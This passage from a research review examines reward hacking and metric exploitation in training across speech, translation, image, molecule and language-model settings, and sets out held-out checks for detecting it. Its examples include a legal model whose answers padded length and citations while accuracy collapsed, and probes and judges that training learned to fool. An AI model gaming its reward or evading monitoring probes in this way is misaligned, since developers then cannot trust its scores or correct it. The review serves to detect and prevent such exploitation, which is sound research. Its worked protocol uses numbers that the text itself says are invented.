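The definition is so strict that a proxy counts as hackable even if it and the true reward disagree only about behaviour that training would never find. Laidlaw and his co-authors require only that optimising the proxy not leave true reward below a baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this standard is weaker and proves that its repaired rewards meet it.

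### How often optimisation does harm, and when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a hackable proxy does harm. They optimised randomly generated proxies in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure counts even tiny drops and depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often real metrics fail. But the experiments show that a proxy can remain a good measure under heavy optimisation even without a guarantee that it will.

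They explain the drops geometrically. Each behaviour is a point in a space, with coordinates that give how often the model takes each action in each situation, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving along it at first raises both rewards. Eventually the point reaches a boundary, for example because a probability cannot exceed 1. Training then continues along the boundary, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

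This suggests a rule for when to stop training. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop once the gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin(θ) times the size of the proxy. With θ = 30 degrees and a proxy of size 1, training stops once the gain falls below 0.5. The rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but it lost on average 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst true reward consistent with θ. It also requires a trustworthy value for θ, since it may give no protection if the true angle is larger.

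### What is proved and what is assumed

All these theorems describe simplified settings. The tail results cover selection from a fixed population, whereas training creates new outputs. Maier and colleagues connect the two by treating harder training as a stricter threshold on the models it could produce. They argue that serious harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since errors can grow along any aspect of quality that the metric leaves out. This worry is reasonable but unproven, because the proofs cover only particular distributions and, as Maier and colleagues stress, nobody can know the tail of the error in advance when the goal has no formal definition.

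Real metrics also fit the assumptions imperfectly. PESQ, Fréchet distance and the entropy reward all have a best possible value, so their scores cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. For such metrics, it matters more whether some bad outputs outscore the best good ones and whether training can reach those bad outputs. Researchers seem to have examined the tails of only two metrics in the eight cases, both reward models, and found them mostly light, as described earlier.

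### The eight cases compared

The table summarises the main experiments and classes each failure as inflation, lost correlation or reversal.

| Case | How the metric enters | Frozen or updated | Gradients through it | Pressure | Main failure | Did quality rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (PESQ) | Only loss | Frozen | Yes | Up to 200 passes through the data | Reversal | No |
| Translation (BLEURT, COMET) | Reward on 12 candidates | Frozen | No | Until the metric peaked | Reversal with BLEURT into German | Unclear, as nobody rated the outputs |
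| Images (Fréchet distance) | Only loss | Frozen, or one encoder updated | Yes | 50 to 100 passes in the main runs | Inflation, with reversal in some runs | Yes, with three encoders |
| Model's own confidence | Reward | Changes with the model | Usually no | Dozens to over 1,000 steps | Reversal | At first |
| KL with a learned reward | Penalty beside the reward | Frozen | Only if KL is in the loss | Well past the best point | Reversal of the reward, not of KL | Up to a peak |
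| Drift penalty (trait corridor) | Penalty | Frozen | Yes | One fine-tuning run | Inflation: remaining drift understated | Mostly, as unwanted traits stayed rare |
| Sparsity | Penalty or fixed limit | Fixed formula | Yes, for the penalty | All of training | Reversal: sparser but less faithful | Partly |
| Probes | Loss or reward | Both | Both | Up to a few hundred updates | Lost correlation when used as a loss | Yes, but little with frozen probes for harmfulness |

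Four features might explain the results: gradients through the metric, a frozen metric, a metric that measures only a narrow aspect of the output, and long training. Each is consistent with several cases but fails to explain at least one.

### Gradients through the metric

The best evidence against passing gradients through a metric comes from comparisons within a single study. Self-certainty collapsed when researchers passed gradients through it, but stayed stable for the length of the experiment when they used it as a relative reward. A harmfulness probe became much less accurate when used as a training loss, while the same probe stayed accurate when used as a reward.

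Fréchet distance fits this explanation worst, since gradients passed through it and people still preferred the results. One reason may be that the training was gentle. Yang and colleagues started from generators that already worked and used a learning rate of only 0.000001 for two of their three families. Training on Inception alone improved the multi-encoder ratio for every generator in those two families. For the smallest iMF model, for example, the ratio fell from 15.29 to 11.34. The same training worsened the ratio for all three models in the JiT family, where the learning rate was ten times as high. But the JiT models also had to learn to generate an image in one step instead of 50, so either difference could be responsible.

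Training without a metric's gradients does not reliably protect the metric either. BLEURT's hotel reviews appeared even though training used only the scores of candidate translations. In the same study, Yan and colleagues trained on BARTScore, which rates text by a language model's probabilities for it. One German-to-English model learned to translate many unrelated sentences as "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. Training on BARTScore also lowered scores on the other metrics in all six translation directions, whereas training on BLEURT did so only for some translations out of English. Yan and colleagues suspect that metrics based on probability favour text that is easy to generate. The entropy rewards that led language models to pad their answers have much the same weakness.

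### Frozen and updated metrics

A frozen metric has the same blind spots throughout training. Refitting probes greatly reduced harmful answers. An image encoder that kept learning improved the distances measured by encoders left out of training, but a frozen copy of the same encoder did not.

Confidence rewards are the clearest case where updating a metric does not keep it accurate, because they change with the model at every step and still fail. Updating seems to help only when it brings in outside information, such as the real photographs used to update the encoder or the labelled examples used to refit the probe. Using a frozen copy of the model can even help, since the original probe stayed accurate when the harmfulness reward was computed from one.

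The image experiments also show that an updated critic can worsen results on held-out encoders. When Gao and colleagues added PatchGAN, a network that keeps learning to tell patches of real images from generated ones, FID improved from 1.00 to 0.90, but the ratio for the three held-out encoders rose from 8.45 to 8.90. Their own method lowered that ratio.

When Gao and colleagues compared starting points for the encoder that keeps learning, Inception did better than SigLIP and MAE. They suggest that Inception is more sensitive to fine texture. But they updated all of Inception's weights, while memory limits restricted the other two to LoRA, so Inception may have done better simply because it could change more.

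### How much of the output the metric covers

If a metric ignores part of the output, that part can get worse during training. Image generators trained on three encoders did far better on held-out encoders than those trained on Inception alone. Speech models rewarded for DNSMOS, UTMOS and word accuracy together beat the model they started from, while a model rewarded for DNSMOS alone ranked below it.

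The speech experiment fits worst with the idea that adding metrics helps. Scores from four quality predictors rose together, but listeners heard no improvement. Adding metrics helps only if an output that one metric overrates gets a low score from another, and four predictors trained on similar ratings may make the same errors.

It is hard to tell in advance which metrics share errors. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same language model tend to agree, such as BLEURT and BERTScore, which both use BERT. Yet combining these two prevented the collapse, probably because BERTScore compares texts word by word, which made it harder for a hotel review unrelated to the source to score well.

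Wider coverage would not help with the sparsity penalty, whose fault is that it rewards the wrong property.

### Length of training

Longer training makes a model more likely to produce an error that the metric rewards, and then to repeat it. Training on confidence rewards usually raised accuracy before lowering it, and quality as scored by the gold reward model also rose and then fell. Researchers also often use a metric to choose which checkpoint to keep. De Oliveira and colleagues kept the one with the best PESQ on validation data, and Yan and colleagues kept the one that scored best on the metric they had trained on. This suits experiments on exploitation, but it gives the metric's errors another chance to affect the result.

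Confidence training on small sets of problems fits this explanation worst. Models trained on small sets stayed stable for as many steps as it took models trained on larger sets to start exploiting the metric, so the number of steps can't account for the difference. The distance a model has moved from its starting point may be a better measure of pressure, since the smaller sets also seemed to cause less drift. But KL divergence, which measures that distance, isn't comparable across all optimization methods either, as the comparison of best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning showed.

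### Factors that change together

Training on PESQ ruined the output and training on Fréchet distance improved it, but the experiments differed in several ways that could explain this, and we can't tell from the comparison which mattered most. The speech model learned its task from PESQ alone, whereas the image generators already worked before they were trained on Fréchet distance. PESQ scores one recording against one reference, and Fréchet distance compares whole collections. The successful image runs also used several encoders and a low learning rate.

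The comparisons that changed only one thing deserve more weight than the table as a whole. They favor using probes and self-certainty as rewards rather than training on their gradients, refitting probes rather than freezing them when the aim is to reduce harmful answers, and, for images, letting the extra encoder learn rather than freezing it. Nobody seems to have repeated any of these comparisons with the same design across speech, translation and language models, so it is unclear how far each result extends.

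The choice of published experiments adds another bias. De Oliveira and colleagues wanted to show that PESQ can fail, and even added a term rewarding distortion to one model. Yang and colleagues were trying to build better image generators and tuned their method until it worked. The table is therefore better evidence of what can happen to a metric than of how often it happens.

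## Which held-out checks reveal exploitation

To find out whether a training run exploited its metric, a developer needs an independent measurement, one that is unlikely to make the same errors as the metric. The table lists six kinds of check, from least to most independent.

| Check | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric on new data | Exploits that work on any input | PESQ reached 3.82 on unfamiliar noise, but listeners rated the recordings below the untreated ones |
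| Related metric | Errors that both metrics share | Selecting translations by COMET also raised CometKiwi, while chrF fell |
| Metric from a different family | Real gains of a kind it does not measure | BLEU never ranked a small translation model above a larger one, but annotators did |
| Refitted detector | Whether behaviour changed | New probes detected harmfulness equally well whether or not a model still gave harmful answers |
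| True labels or outcomes | Anything the labels do not cover | The PESQ model's output had hardly more word errors than the noisy input (8.5% against 8.3%) |
| Blind human judgement | Errors that people cannot notice | Listeners gave the highest ratings to a speech system that invented speech sounds |

A more independent check isn't always more useful, since human ratings can be too few or too noisy to show a small change. It may also need a second check. Listeners' ratings and word errors together would have revealed both speech failures in the last two rows, but either alone would have missed one.

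### Why new data is not enough

Testing on new data reveals overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on others. Exploitation instead relies on a flaw in the metric, which is present on every dataset. If a model has learned a trick that works on any input, the trick also raises its score on new inputs.

*Better Call Reward* trained a legal-reasoning model with a reward that counted citations, legal terms and words. On 320 held-out questions, the average answer grew from 107 to 193 words, and citations and legal terms became about eleven times as common. Recalculating the reward on these questions would have made the training look successful, but accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

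Checking responses against the correct answers revealed the failure but did not fully explain it. The share of responses that gave a yes or no in the required format fell from 90% before training to 11% afterwards. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, so the limit may have cut many answers off. The model was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, compared with 56% before training, but 35 answers are too few to tell whether its legal reasoning had changed.

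### A diagnostic built from the same features

The study's diagnostic score, meant to detect answers that only look lawyerly, clustered near 0.99 after training. It used the same three features as the reward, and its scaling let length dominate. Before the score was converted to a 0-to-1 scale, one extra citation added about 0.04 to it, while the 86 extra words added about 2. Training pushed most responses up to the length limit, so their diagnostic scores converged.

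The diagnostic was still somewhat useful as a warning, since its average on the 320 questions rose from 0.84 to 0.98. But it ranked answers poorly even before training, when answers with higher scores were slightly less likely to be correct.

The collapse to 0.99 comes from the smaller held-out set of 84 questions and a single training run. The model answered 42 of the 84 correctly at the first early checkpoint, 37 at the second and 28 at the third. The drop from 42 to 37 could easily be due to chance, while the drop from 42 to 28 is about two standard errors.

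Another diagnostic in the study checked whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names found in the trained model's answers to the 84 questions passed, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which may be a garbled version of the real case Bowers v. Hardwick. Only looking up each case in a database would show whether it exists.

### Control scores in molecule generation

Drug researchers face the same problem when a generator proposes molecules and a predictor estimates whether each would act on a chosen protein. Laboratory tests would settle the question, but Liu and Liu (2026) report in *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* that such tests remain rare. Researchers therefore often check one predictor against another.

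Renz and colleagues designed a careful version of this check in 2019, which Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They divided the known molecules for a protein at random into halves A and B, then trained three predictors of the same type:

- The optimisation predictor learned from half A, and its score guided the generator.
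- The model control also learned from half A, but with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from half B.

The optimisation predictor and the model control were trained on the same data, so if a molecule scores highly on the first but not the second, the generator has apparently exploited a quirk of the optimisation predictor. If the model control also gives a high score and only the data control gives a low one, the generator has apparently exploited something peculiar to half A. These comparisons don't reveal an error that all three predictors share, because it produces no gap between their scores.

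Renz and colleagues ran three generators on data for three proteins. The optimisation score rose while both control scores lagged and sometimes fell. They concluded that the generators exploited both kinds of bias, and suggested stopping optimisation when the control scores stop rising. The drawback is that the data reserved for the control can't help train the optimisation predictor.

Langevin and colleagues replied that the predictors might have disagreed before any optimisation. They set aside 10% of the molecules, added close chemical variants to get smoother estimates, and scored them with all three predictors. Among the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the data control's scores already differed from the optimisation predictor's by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the protein EGFR, molecules that scored 0.5 to 0.6 on the optimisation predictor scored below 0.2 on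 the data control. A generator could therefore create a gap just by finding more molecules like these.

They then estimated which control scores to expect during generation. For each generated molecule, they randomly drew ten control scores from held-out molecules with similar optimisation scores. The actual control scores never fell below the range containing 95% of these draws, so the original disagreement could explain the whole gap. The disagreement probably arose because the datasets were small and noisy, with 667 to 842 molecules each, of which only 40 to 140 were active.

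The gap largely disappeared on two tasks where the predictors agreed from the start. For one, Langevin and colleagues used a new dataset and paired each molecule in half A with a similar one in half B. For the other, they reused one of the original datasets but made the predictors less sensitive to chance patterns by changing their settings. They also started the generators from held-out molecules in the same dataset, while Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large general database, so either change could have helped close the gap.

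Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the reply does not rule out exploitation. No held-out EGFR molecule scored above about 0.6, so they had no baseline for generated molecules with higher scores. Even on the tasks where all three predictors agreed, the control scores could not reveal that some generated molecules were implausible as drugs, with repeated rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

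Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023) examined the dispute in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*. They treated an existing predictor as the truth, so they knew the correct score of every molecule, and trained new predictors on samples of its scores. This let them divide the error in a generator's estimated performance into two parts:

estimated score − true score = data error + model error

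The data error comes from training the predictor on a limited sample. The model error would remain even with unlimited data, because the predictor cannot represent the truth exactly and the generator moves to unfamiliar molecules. With 128 training molecules, the model error was about twice the data error. Larger samples reduced the data error.

A data control can reveal only the data error, and Kajino and colleagues prove that it measures even this poorly. The test data have to train a second predictor, not just provide an average as in ordinary machine learning. That predictor has its own errors, and the resulting bias can be as large as the one researchers want to measure.

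They recommend the bootstrap instead. It draws a new sample from the dataset with replacement, trains a new predictor and generator on it, and compares the new and original predictors' scores for the new generator's molecules. Averaging 20 repetitions corrected part of the data error. The model error fell only when they kept the generator close to known molecules, which also lowered true performance.

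Optimisation can inflate these scores, as Renz and colleagues showed. But a gap between predictors does not prove exploitation, as Langevin and colleagues pointed out, because the gap may have existed before optimisation. A developer needs to know how large it was then.

### Held-out predictors and automatic judges

A comparison method can also provide a baseline for a held-out check. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that searches for RNA sequences that fold into a given shape. According to the predictor that guided the search, the program solved 43 of 60 targets. A second predictor, which the search had never used, confirmed only two of those 43 designs. The second predictor did confirm 26 designs that a standard solver produced for the same 43 targets, so strictness alone doesn't explain the low count.

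Chen and colleagues warn that their predictors rely on the same kind of energy parameters. Keeping a predictor out of the search therefore doesn't make it fully independent.

In some fields, two credible predictors barely agree. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) describes optimising molecules for one binding score and checking the best 50 with another. The new method did better than its rival on the second score, 6.29 to 5.91 in one test and 6.23 to 5.51 in the other. But the rank correlation between the two scores was below 0.3 for both methods' molecules. The second score can therefore help compare the methods, but a low value for one molecule is only weak evidence of exploitation. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) reports similarly weak agreement,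 about 0.25, between two structure predictors on 255 protein binder designs.

A predictor can remain useful under optimisation. In *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026), a predictor was trained to estimate docking scores, which are themselves estimates of how well a molecule fits a protein. Its correlation with those scores stayed positive on generated molecules, though it varied much more between runs. This check only compares the predictor with the docking score. Liu and Liu note that adding atoms can inflate docking scores, so a molecule can do well on both the predictor and the docking score and still bind poorly.

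Language models that judge other models' work also need checking against outcomes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, compared judges' verdicts with records of whether an AI agent had completed a customer-service task. A judge with a general rubric passed 17.3% of the failed attempts. A rubric developed from labelled examples lowered this to 11.5%, a difference of only three attempts. The two judges did not differ significantly in their overall agreement with the outcomes. The share of failures that a judge passes matters more for detecting exploitation than its overall agreement, because exploited outputs are failures that look like successes.

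### When a check stops being held out

A check is no longer held out once a developer uses it to choose a checkpoint or a penalty strength, because the chosen option's score on that check is then partly due to luck.

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on 84 questions. The standard error of each score is about 5.5 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the top checkpoint would score about 60%. The inflation is usually smaller for real checkpoints because their scores are not independent.

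*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) measures this bias for rules that decide which people should receive a limited treatment. When researchers learned and evaluated a rule on the same data, the estimated benefit was too high by 23.6% on artificial data and 6.9% on one other dataset, but it was not too high on two more datasets. A common remedy, cross-fitting, trains the outcome predictor on one part of the data and applies it to another. Cross-fitting made the bias worse, perhaps because the rule was still learned from the data used to evaluate it.

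The simplest safeguard is to keep two labelled sets. The developer uses the development set as often as necessary and the final set only once, after fixing all choices.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model to summarise news articles and wants fewer unsupported claims. A probe gives each summary a support score from 0 to 100, and training adds a penalty of strength λ for low scores. As a check, people compare 1,000 summaries with the original articles, and the supported share is the percentage of summaries in which they find no unsupported claim. The numbers below are invented.

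1. **Baseline relation.** The developer measures several models that never trained on the probe. Their supported share is close to 40 + 0.5 × support score, usually within 2 points.
2. **Run without the penalty.** This run uses the same data and number of steps, and shows what ordinary fine-tuning does.
3. **Random-direction penalty.** The developer replaces the probe's direction with a random one and matches the size of the penalty at λ = 0.1. This shows whether any pressure on the activations would have the same effect.
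4. **Sweep of penalty strength.** The developer repeats the run with several values of λ.

The last numerical column shows how well the original probe still separates supported from unsupported summaries in an existing labelled collection.

| Run | Support score | Expected supported share | Measured supported share | Original probe's AUROC | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60 | 70% | 70% | 0.95 | Starting point |
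| No penalty | 56 | 68% | 68% | 0.90 | Ordinary drift |
| Random direction | 57 | 68.5% | 68% | 0.90 | No effect beyond drift |
| λ = 0.03 | 64 | 72% | 72% | 0.90 | Real gain |
| λ = 0.1 | 76 | 78% | 75% | 0.88 | Real gain, perhaps slightly inflated |
| λ = 0.3 | 88 | 84% | 75% | 0.74 | Inflation |
| λ = 1 | 96 | 88% | 61% | 0.55 | Reversal |

The probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.90 even in the run without the penalty, so the penalty did not cause this part of the decline. Compared with that run, the penalty at λ = 0.1 raises the supported share by 7 points, from 68% to 75%, but the gain over the starting model is only 5 points.

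Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, the support score rises by 12 points, but the supported share does not change. The extra score is inflation, though the model is still better than without the penalty. At λ = 1, the support score is highest, but the summaries are worse than with no penalty.

The random-direction run did not also reach 75%, which rules out the possibility that the gain came from restricting the activations in general and had little to do with the probe's direction. The shuffled control in the owl experiment raised the same doubt.

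The developer should set the rules for choosing a model before seeing the results. With 1,000 summaries per run, the difference in supported share between two runs has a standard error of about 2 points. A reasonable rule is to take the smallest λ whose supported share is within 2 points of the best, which here gives λ = 0.1.

A similar rule can determine when to stop training. The developer checks the supported share every 200 steps, stops after two checks in a row below the best so far, and returns to the best checkpoint. Suppose that in the run with λ = 0.1, the supported share peaks at 75% at step 600, then falls to 74% at step 800 and 72% at step 1,000, while the support score rises from 76 to 85. The developer then stops training at step 1,000 and keeps the checkpoint from step 600.

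The development set can no longer give a fair estimate after these choices, so the developer labels 1,000 new summaries from the chosen model and 1,000 from the run without the penalty. If the results are 73% and 68%, the gain to report is 5 points, and the other 2 points were probably luck in the selection. That gain is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

To compare two training methods, it helps to train them to the same score on the reward metric first. Otherwise, one could look less prone to exploitation only because it had optimised the reward less. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes training several image generators until each had an aesthetics score of about 6.0, then comparing them on metrics outside the reward.

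If a reward has several terms, the developer should also check which of them rose. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) reports a 17% rise in total reward that came mostly from a term for varied chemical composition. The term for energy, which matters for a crystal's stability, improved only slightly. The audit found no outright exploit, but 7.5% of the successful crystals contained a single element, because the reward had no term for the number of elements.

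### How many human comparisons are needed

Small changes in human preference take many comparisons to detect. Suppose raters see one output from each of two models, in random order and without labels, and choose the better one. If the models are equally good, each should win 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent comparisons is about

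[1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.05² ≈ 780

A 10-point change needs only about 195, because the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the change.

Testing each model against the same third model, instead of against each other, takes more comparisons because both win rates have sampling error. Detecting a rise in win rate from 50% to 55% this way takes about 1,565 comparisons per model, or 3,130 in total.

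These figures assume independent votes. If five people judge every pair of outputs and their votes have a correlation of 0.2, the number of votes must grow by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 1,400. The speech study that used UTMOS to rank candidates collected 600 votes. Even if all of them had been independent, the study could have reliably detected only changes of about 6 points or more. It had enough votes to detect the 13-point preference it found, but would probably have missed a 5-point one.
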